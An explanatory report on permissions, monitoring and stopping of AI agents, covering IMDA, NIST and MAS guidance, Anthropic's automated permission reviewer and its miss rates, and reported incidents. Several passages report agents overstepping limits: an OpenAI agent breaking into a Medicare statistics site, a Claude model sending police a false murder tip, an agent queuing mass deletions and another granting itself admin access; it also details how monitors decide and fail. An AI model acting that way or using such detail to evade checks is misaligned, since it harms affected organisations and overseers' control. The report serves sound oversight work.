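An organisation can tell an agent in its prompt not to edit contracts, or it can configure the contract system to refuse the agent's edits. IMDA prefers the second approach, especially for higher-risk actions. In its advice on OpenClaw, the personal assistant behind the gym incident, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in a prompt. Users also tend to write such limits differently, whereas a limit set in the system can be the same for everyone.

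A model has to interpret an instruction in its prompt along with any text an attacker has managed to insert. A block in the contract system works even if the model misunderstands the rule or follows the attacker. IMDA accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, are too varied for fixed rules. A second model may recognise harmful content better than a list of banned words. IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

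Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, applied system-enforced limits to the agent that runs its monthly payroll. The agent calculates salaries and government contributions, checks expense claims and prepares the payment. IMDA's case study describes how the company restricts it:

1. Before each payroll cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that covers that cycle only. It states which employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the rules and caps for expenses, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The ceiling equals base salaries plus a margin.
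2. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware. The agent sees only reference codes for employees and the categories of any problems found.
3. Every action passes through the protected hardware, which compares it with the credential. Anything outside the limits is blocked before it happens and goes into a tamper-proof record.

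Limits on an agent's data and transfers work without the agent having to recognise an attack. A malicious expense claim might persuade the agent to reveal an employee's salary or send the company's entire bank balance, but the agent does not have the salary figure, and the hardware would block a transfer above the ceiling.

The agent can still make mistakes within the ceiling. If base salaries came to $500,000 and the director allowed a 5% margin, the agent could wrongly approve up to $25,000 in expenses, as long as each claim satisfied the other rules. The arrangement also depends on the director setting the right limits every month. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study gives no results from attacks or errors, so it is better evidence that the design is possible than that it works when they occur.

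### What remains unsolved

Payroll suits this treatment because the company knows the steps, the payees and the approximate total in advance. Many tasks people want to give agents are less predictable. Login systems have trouble with shared agents and sub-agents, and IMDA acknowledges another gap where permissions must change with the context.

#### Permissions that change with the context

An agent that investigates lost parcels may need only the order, or it may also need the courier's records and the customer's payment history, depending on what it finds. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Granting everything in advance gives the agent too much access for most parcels. Asking a person each time brings back approval fatigue. Software could decide instead, but it would have to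 determine whether each case requires the payment history, and an attacker would try to make that access seem necessary.

Newer standards such as Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST mentions, let software request narrower permissions than general access to a service. In the parcel example, the agent could request access to one customer's payments from one week. The organisation still has to decide when to grant such requests.

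#### Agents that act for several people

Suppose an agent in a team's chat channel takes requests from a manager, who is allowed to see salaries, and an intern, who is not. If the agent has both people's permissions, the intern can get salaries from it. If it has only the permissions they share, it cannot use salaries to help the manager with the budget. Applying the permissions of whoever is asking addresses both problems, but the agent may remember salaries it looked up for the manager that morning and repeat them to the intern. A check on the salary database would not prevent this, because the agent would not need to open the database again.

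Combining data that is harmless on its own can cause a similar leak. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The intern might be allowed to see a department's total pay and a list of its staff, but if the department has only one employee, an answer that combines the two reveals that person's salary.

#### Agents that create other agents

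When an agent creates a sub-agent, it has to give the sub-agent access or arrange for it to obtain its own. Ideally, permissions shrink at every step, so that an agent with access to 100 customer files gives a sub-agent only the five it needs. A specification called Transaction Tokens, still being developed, is meant to carry details of the original authorisation along the chain so that each system can check this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would also prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

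It is fairly easy to cap a sub-agent's access at its creator's level, but harder to ensure that the sub-agent gets less, because the creator usually decides how to divide the work and may decide badly. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. An agent that makes the same mistake when setting up a sub-agent could pass on all of its own access.

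Withdrawing access is difficult too. If an organisation shuts down an agent that has created ten sub-agents, it must find and stop all ten, including any that run on another company's systems.

Engineers have not agreed on a common way to handle these problems. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes many proposals, including two independent ones that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, the widely used standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, is using the other in its work. A company that builds its own system now may have to replace parts of it later.

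### NIST's unfinished work

NIST is trying to show organisations how to apply existing standards to agents. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April, according to NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses. The centre plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as "planned" in the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

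In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to a service, on 15 September. The August post on common identity mistakes led to a second in October, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis.

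The initial project covers agents that organisations use internally, where they have more control. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though the centre might cover public-facing or individual agents later. This is a sensible place to start, but the guide may not help a gym whose customers send agents to its booking system.

A separate NIST project aims to adapt SP 800-53, the institute's catalogue of security controls, to AI. Each adaptation, known as an overlay, would set out how the controls apply to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and systems of several agents. The only outline available there, dated January 2026, covers predictive AI, so organisations do not yet have even a draft NIST overlay to apply to agents.

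The names may also confuse readers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October, and the identity project's page now refers to "SI agents". Documents issued before the order keep the old wording, so that page links to a concept paper about AI agents. The new terms do not mean that the projects now cover more advanced systems.

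### What users do with limits they can remove

Better standards will achieve little if people switch off the limits. Anthropic published figures on how people used permissions in Claude Code as of June 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had manually created a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
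| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a program through an interpreter such as Python. The two are almost equivalent in practice, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. If both percentages refer to all active users, as seems likely, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything.

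These rules suppress requests for approval without giving the agent's account any new rights. But when a coding agent runs under a developer's own account, the approval prompt may be the main limit on the agent's use of everything the developer can reach. Removing the prompt turns permission for one command into permission for nearly all commands, and that permission does not expire when the task ends.

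The figures are limited evidence about high-stakes work. Some of those sessions probably ran in sealed-off test environments, where bypassing the checks is reasonable. Anthropic's commercial interest in its automated check is another reason for caution. Even so, the figures measure what people did, not what they said in a survey, and a quarter of sessions is too many to attribute to a few careless users.

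Organisations should therefore put important limits where individual users cannot remove them, such as in the database or the payment system. Anthropic's automated check partly does this by suspending rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but those rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. NIST similarly concludes that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one.

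### The cost of restriction

An agent's permissions tend to grow unless someone has the job of removing the ones it does not use. When an agent lacks access it needs, it fails visibly, often on its first day, and somebody asks for more. Excess access doesn't stop the agent from working, so nobody has an immediate reason to reduce it until something goes wrong.

Some of agents' value also comes from broad access. IMDA describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much information as possible. If engineers are planning an upgrade, the system can flag a marketing campaign that the upgrade might disrupt, which an agent confined to engineering documents could not do.

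The company set tighter limits on an agent that talks to outsiders. The agent works from a special dataset, and employees vet incoming messages before it sees them. This keeps most of the internal benefit while reducing what a stranger can extract. However, the company's other agents decide what goes into the dataset. If one of them misjudges a document, the agent that talks to outsiders may receive a trade secret, so it would be safer to exclude confidential files by a fixed rule.

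MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, accepts a larger loss of usefulness. It normally confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's platform, because the supplier may not have tested what happens when they act elsewhere. For instance, an agent in the company's sales software could not update a record in its finance software without special approval. Employees have to do some of that work themselves, but a fault in one supplier's agent is less likely to spread.

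MSD's approach is the better starting point for high-stakes work because a company can widen an agent's access after finding a need, but it cannot recover data that an agent has leaked.

### Harm within the limits

A reader commenting on NIST's August post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". An agent allowed to send email can send a false one, and an agent allowed to delete old records can delete the wrong ones. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands in time, but the agent's permissions apparently would not have stopped them.

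NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials. For example, a correctly configured agent could find an old administrator password in a shared folder. Before deploying the agent, the company would have to find and remove such passwords from every system the agent can reach.

Limits on quantity can contain some of the remaining harm. For an agent that issues refunds, the largest possible loss is the maximum refund multiplied by the number of refunds allowed per hour and the number of hours before someone stops it. With a $500 maximum, 40 refunds an hour and eight hours before anyone stops the agent, the company could lose up to $160,000. If it lowered the maximum to $100 and stopped the agent within an hour, it would lose at most $4,000. This calculation does not work for confidential information,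 because an agent can leak an entire customer list in one permitted email, so the safest course is to keep the list out of the agent's reach.

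## Monitoring an agent and stopping it in time

Permissions can limit how much money a faulty refund agent loses per hour, but the total loss also depends on how quickly monitoring detects the fault and whether someone can then stop the agent.

Monitoring consists of logging what the agent does, monitoring its actions live, and auditing the records later. Live monitoring means checking actions as they happen, or just before, so that a person or another program can step in. An audit is a search for problems that nobody noticed at the time. For the refund agent, the log would list every payment. A live monitor might pause the agent after five refunds to the same bank account, and an audit at the end of the month might find that the agent had been refunding delivery charges against company policy.

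If a company logs everything an agent does but nobody reads the logs, it can work out afterward how it lost money, but the logs won't help it prevent the loss. Live monitoring needs records too, because without them the company can't tell later whether the monitor stopped the right actions.

### The EU's logging and monitoring duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example,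 must decide which events fit the general description.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Like the Act's oversight duties, these requirements do not apply yet.

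The phrase "under their control" matters because agents often run on a supplier's servers. An employer that rents a recruitment agent may hold no logs unless its contract entitles it to them, which is one reason IMDA tells deployers to ask suppliers for records of tool calls. Six months can also be too short for harms that people notice late. If the agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant began to suspect discrimination in September, the employer and the supplier could both have lawfully deleted the logs by then.

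Article 26 does not specify how often a deployer must check the system, or whether anyone must watch it live. It also does not require the deployer to tell outsiders when the agent has damaged their websites or records. Data protection law requires notice of some breaches of personal data, but an agent can do a lot of harm that involves no personal data.

### What to record

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a much fuller list than the Act does, but their list is voluntary. The right-hand column applies their main items to the refund agent.

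| What to record | What it could reveal about a refund |
|---|---|
| User prompts | Who asked for the refund, and in what words |
| Tool calls and their results | The payment the agent requested, and whether the bank accepted it |
| Information retrieved, and its source | Whether the agent read the order or only the customer's complaint |
| Use of memory | Whether the agent relied on something left over from another customer's case |
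| Internal reasoning and decisions | Why the agent treated the customer as eligible, by its own account |
| Changes of identity or privilege | Whether somebody raised the agent's refund limit shortly beforehand |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent asked for the payment |

The agencies want agents to have no write access to these logs. They also want several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with the records of the systems it used. The gym incident shows why this comparison is needed, because the agent described its cancellation of a stranger's place as a test, while the booking system would have recorded an ordinary cancellation.

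Recording the agent's reasoning is useful but needs the same caution. The agencies recommend software that flags differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A complete log is also difficult to use. The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of background material make logs very big, and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Some tools also operate outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. The agencies recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but they don't explain how to decide in advance what is critical. A log of every prompt,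 memory and retrieved record is also a privacy risk, because it is another copy of the organisation's most sensitive data, and the organisation has to restrict access to it.

### How one automated reviewer works

Software increasingly does the live checking that people cannot keep up with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of one such reviewer, the check that has since replaced most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. Some routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without it. Other actions, including most commands that could do serious damage, go through these steps:

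1. A language model reads the session so far and gives a one-word answer, to block or allow the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
3. If it still decides to block, the agent receives a refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

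The quick answer keeps the check cheap, because most actions pass at that point and the slower reasoning is needed only for the rest.

The model applies more than twenty rules about what to block, including permanent deletion, sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging, and changing shared systems. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer cluster. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is designed to block such a deletion, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

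#### Why the check never reads the agent's explanations

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent wrote about its actions, because an agent can produce persuasive reasons for a bad decision and the check could accept them. For instance, the agent might claim that the user had already approved something similar.

Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages and files, from the check's input to protect it from prompt injection. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows them. The page cannot divert the check, which never read it, and the check still receives the agent's attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. That is enough to block the action. A separate scanner examines the page before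 the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

Withholding the agent's text and tool results from the check has a drawback. If the agent tries to delete a job by its number and the user never gave one, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Still, when Anthropic tested the alternatives, the check missed more overeager actions if it could also read this material. When it could read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

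Agents that create sub-agents need an extra step. A reviewer watching only the sub-agent would mistake the main agent's instructions for a user's, so every task would seem authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the main agent hands over the work, while it is still clear who chose the task. It runs the check again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has diverted it.

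An organisation could apply the same principle to its human approvers by showing them the user's request and the exact action before any explanation from the agent.

### How often the check is wrong

An automated reviewer can stop a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and false negatives on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

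With the quick answer alone, the check stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. After adding the slower reasoning, it stopped only 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. That may be a sensible trade for a coding assistant, whose users would soon switch off a check that kept interrupting them, but it is less clearly right for an agent that makes payments.

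The 17% is also uncertain. If the 52 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. But they were not random, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. This excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the real rate may well be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. The user is much better placed than any software to spot this kind of mistake. Anthropic accepted that the check was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, but its later experiment with 1,053 testers makes it doubtful that many people do.

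Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of the check. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left open the scope or risk of the necessary action, then examined 253 actions that changed something. The check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (uncertainty range 73.8% to 87.4%) and stopped 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed. They attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the deliberately ambiguous requests and do not regard the results as contradictory.

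Anthropic has improved the check since then, partly by working with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that designed attacks to defeat it. The results so far vary widely with the cases:

| Cases | When | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | March | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | April | 81.0% |
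| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers | August | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before improvements | August | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | August | 7% |

The check seems good at recognising actions that would be dangerous in almost any circumstances, but poor at recognising those that are dangerous only because of what the user meant. No one has published a repeat of the April test on the improved version, so it is unclear how much the improvements help with ambiguous requests.

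In a test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. This was the most impressive result but perhaps the least informative, because nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Without the check, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09%.

A deployer therefore cannot apply the miss rate from a supplier's announcement to its own work. The owner of the refund agent would have to write its own test cases, including refunds that look reasonable but no manager has authorised.

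### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-positive rate produces many alerts when dangerous actions are rare. The table applies Anthropic's March rates to a hypothetical company whose agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes that a person spends two minutes on each alert.

| | Quick answer only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | About 9 of 10 | About 8 of 10 |
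| False alarms | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 2% |
| Time to review all alerts | 284 hours | Nearly 14 hours |

With both steps, the check misses 17% of the 10 dangerous actions and catches about 8. It also stops about 400 (0.4%) of the other 99,990 actions. Only about 8 of some 408 alerts are therefore real, and reviewing them all at two minutes each takes 13.6 hours. Relying on the quick answer alone would catch one more dangerous action but add about 270 hours of review.

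The check still helps a great deal. Reviewing all 100,000 actions would take more than 3,300 hours, and a flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one. But a reviewer who has dismissed fifty alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, so a long queue of alerts could cause the same approval fatigue the check was meant to prevent.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how well the agent behaves. If 100 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, about 17% of the alerts would be real. As the agent becomes safer, a larger share of its alerts are false, and it becomes harder to keep reviewers interested. For half the alerts to be real in the original example, the check could stop no more than about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

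Anthropic mostly avoids this problem because the refusal goes to the agent, not to a person. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads only to a retry. This suits programming, where there are often several ways to reach the same result. A refund agent has no other way to pay a customer, so the customer doesn't get the money unless someone reviews the refusal. In high-stakes work, a refusal may also be the first sign of an attack, so a person has reason to review it even if the agent has continued with the task.

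A company that can't review every alert could start with those involving large sums or permanent effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing high-risk incidents. But ranking alerts doesn't help with the roughly two dangerous actions that never trigger one. The company probably won't find those actions without an audit, and only the agent's permissions can limit the damage they do.

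### Stopping the agent

A monitor's response to an agent's action can range from emailing a member of staff, who may not read the message until later, to blocking the action itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks actions in the company's test environments. When it detects a model's attempt to escape the environment or unexpected access to the internet, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The damage does not depend on how quickly the person reacts, because the action has already failed by the time the alert arrives.

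The agencies recommend a similar but more gradual measure, which is to reduce an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The refund agent might lose permission to pay more than $50 until a manager has reviewed its recent work. If the alarm is false, reducing permissions does less harm than a full stop, so the company can set a more sensitive trigger.

#### When no reviewer answers

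An agent that waits for a person needs a rule for when nobody responds. The six agencies want agents to stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer in uncertain situations. Anthropic's coding agent stops and brings in the user after three refused actions in a row or twenty in one session. If it is running in the background and can't ask anyone, the software ends the process. These limits also stop an agent that keeps trying different ways to reach the same forbidden result.

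Stopping an agent can be unsafe. If someone halts an agent while it is moving customer records between two databases, both may be left incomplete. For this reason, Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state, and designers have to decide beforehand what that state is. The agencies suggest that agents keep some functions when others fail. The refund agent, for example, could stop making payments but still accept requests and queue them for staff.

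#### Rollback

In the agencies' guidance, rollback means returning a system to an earlier version whose behaviour was known to be good. This helps if an update has made an agent unreliable, but it does not reverse anything the agent has already done, such as issuing refunds. The agencies list reversibility after a task separately, and an organisation needs both.

Reversing an agent's actions can be difficult even in an ordinary database. Suppose a company makes a backup at nine o'clock, the agent corrupts some records at ten, and staff notice at noon. If they restore the backup, they lose three hours of everyone's work. To reverse only the agent's changes, they need a separate record of each change that shows whether the agent made it, which the database cannot provide if the agent works under an employee's login.

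Some actions can be reversed only for a while. A company may be able to cancel a refund before the bank processes it, but afterwards it has to ask the customer to return the money.

Actions that are irreversible as soon as they happen, such as emailing a confidential file to an outsider, have to be checked beforehand. A short delay is an alternative to human approval. If the system holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, a slower and more careful monitor has time to examine each one and prevent a disclosure. The delay only helps if something checks the email during that time.

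### What people do when they can step in

Human-on-the-loop oversight assumes that people will watch an agent and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few large studies of whether they do. It compares new and experienced users of the company's coding agent, and was published in February, before the automated check replaced most prompts.

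New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the view that experienced users stop paying attention. But some of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was an exceptionally heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

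Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists. The study therefore shows that users remain involved, but not that they stop dangerous actions in time.

A person monitoring an agent would often have little time to notice a problem and react, because half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But some turns are too long to monitor easily. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

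The agent itself also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, with a lower share for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough estimates because a Claude model made the classifications and Anthropic could not see what customers did with the agents' results.

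If people approved every irreversible action and left the rest to software, they would have to review 800 of every 100,000 actions at the 0.8% rate. At two minutes each, that would take nearly 27 hours, about twice as long as the alerts in the earlier example. The 0.8% also comes from a sample in which nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where changes can usually be undone. An agent that writes to customers or makes payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

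### Two incidents that nobody noticed for weeks

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally without the safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, it found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data.

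The documents make it possible to see where the time went. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
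| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the website was vulnerable | 88 |

The prime minister's office and several security bodies learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long to report it and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the deputy prime minister described the data as not particularly sensitive.

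OpenAI evidently had records, since its staff could reconstruct the breach weeks later, but it had no live monitor that recognised the break-in and stopped it. The audit then took up to 54 days to find the breach, and at least another 29 days passed before the company told anyone in Australia. That second delay depended on people deciding whom to tell and how urgently, so better detection software would not have shortened it. An organisation can settle those questions before it deploys an agent.

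Services Australia had not detected the intrusion either, and an inquiry is to examine why Australia's security agencies missed it. Fortune reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, twelve days after the email. An organisation attacked by someone else's agent may therefore depend on the agent's owner both to warn it and to explain what happened.

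In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website had not given one.

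According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay unacceptable. The spam marking was fortunate, but it came from the website's defences rather than Anthropic's. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic's warning would have come too late to prevent wasted work or spare a family false hope.

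A monitor that looked only for technical attacks would have had difficulty catching this action. Filling in a public form is ordinary for an agent, but this submission was harmful because it gave false information to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Even so, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This considerably restricted its own research, which suggests that it did not yet trust monitoring to be sufficient on its own.

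Audits can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, staff realised that the search had left out some records, which contained a fourth incident from January.

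Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it was not meant to determine whether milder ones had occurred. The company disclosed the police tip a month later.

A person spending two minutes on each of the 9.2 million records would need about 150 years of full-time work to read them all, so using a model was the only realistic option. But a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots. Adding a reviewer built on another company's model would be a reasonable first step toward the several independent monitoring systems that the agencies recommend.

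## The three conditions in finance, medicine, infrastructure and war

Banks, hospitals, power companies and armed forces had rules about who may make which decisions long before AI agents were available. Those rules largely determine which of the three conditions matters most in each field. Financial supervisors focus on whether an agent is authorised to make a transaction, while medical law focuses on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Infrastructure agencies worry most about what happens when the software fails, and the US military has a standard for human judgement over the use of force.

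### Finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published a white paper on agents in July 2026 together with banks and technology companies. They propose a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

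Under SAFR, every action has to pass a checkpoint after the agent has decided on it and before it takes effect. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the components. Suppose a company's treasury agent wants to pay a supplier:

1. The agent submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The bank looks for the agent in its registry and goes no further if it finds no match.
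2. The bank retrieves the rules that apply. They may come from its own policies, from regulation, from the terms of the product or from the customer's mandate, such as a limit of $50,000 per payment.
3. Software compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically or observe.
4. The bank adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

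A $20,000 payment to a familiar supplier might go through automatically, while one for $80,000 would go to the company's treasurer. Access control handles most payments this way, and people see only the exceptions.

The first step is the weak point because the record includes the agent's own reasons, which Anthropic's automated check excludes. A bank could get similar protection by checking the evidence against its own files and disregarding the agent's explanation.

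SAFR has no legal force. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future guidance will require (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MAS set out its expectations in guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. The first expectation is that boards and senior managers oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. Firms also remain accountable for third-party AI, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

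The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028. A bank may therefore have to say who is responsible for a payment agent a year before it must meet the detailed expectations for controlling it. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents, so the expectations could change before the second stage begins.

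#### Agents that belong to customers

A bank can register its own agents, but it cannot tell whether an agent sent by a customer has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, raised this problem in a speech on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that Chia advised consumers not to give agents their passwords, because there is too little assurance that the agents will act safely and follow instructions.

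As a remedy, MAS proposes a "know your agent" protocol, a counterpart to the "know your customer" checks banks already make. A bank would use it to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) explains that the bank would then decide which transactions to allow based on this information. MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled trial in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments using digital money.

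Chia asked who bears responsibility if an agent transacts incorrectly or goes beyond its instructions. The protocol should help when an agent exceeds its instructions, since the bank would have a record of the mandate. It helps less when the agent makes a mistake within them. If a customer authorises an agent to spend up to $2,000 on flights and the agent books the wrong week, the bank has acted correctly and the agent has stayed within its recorded mandate, so better identification will not determine who pays for the flights.

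#### American and European supervisors

FINRA is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms in the United States. Its *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict its behaviour. These points cover all three conditions, but only as suggestions.

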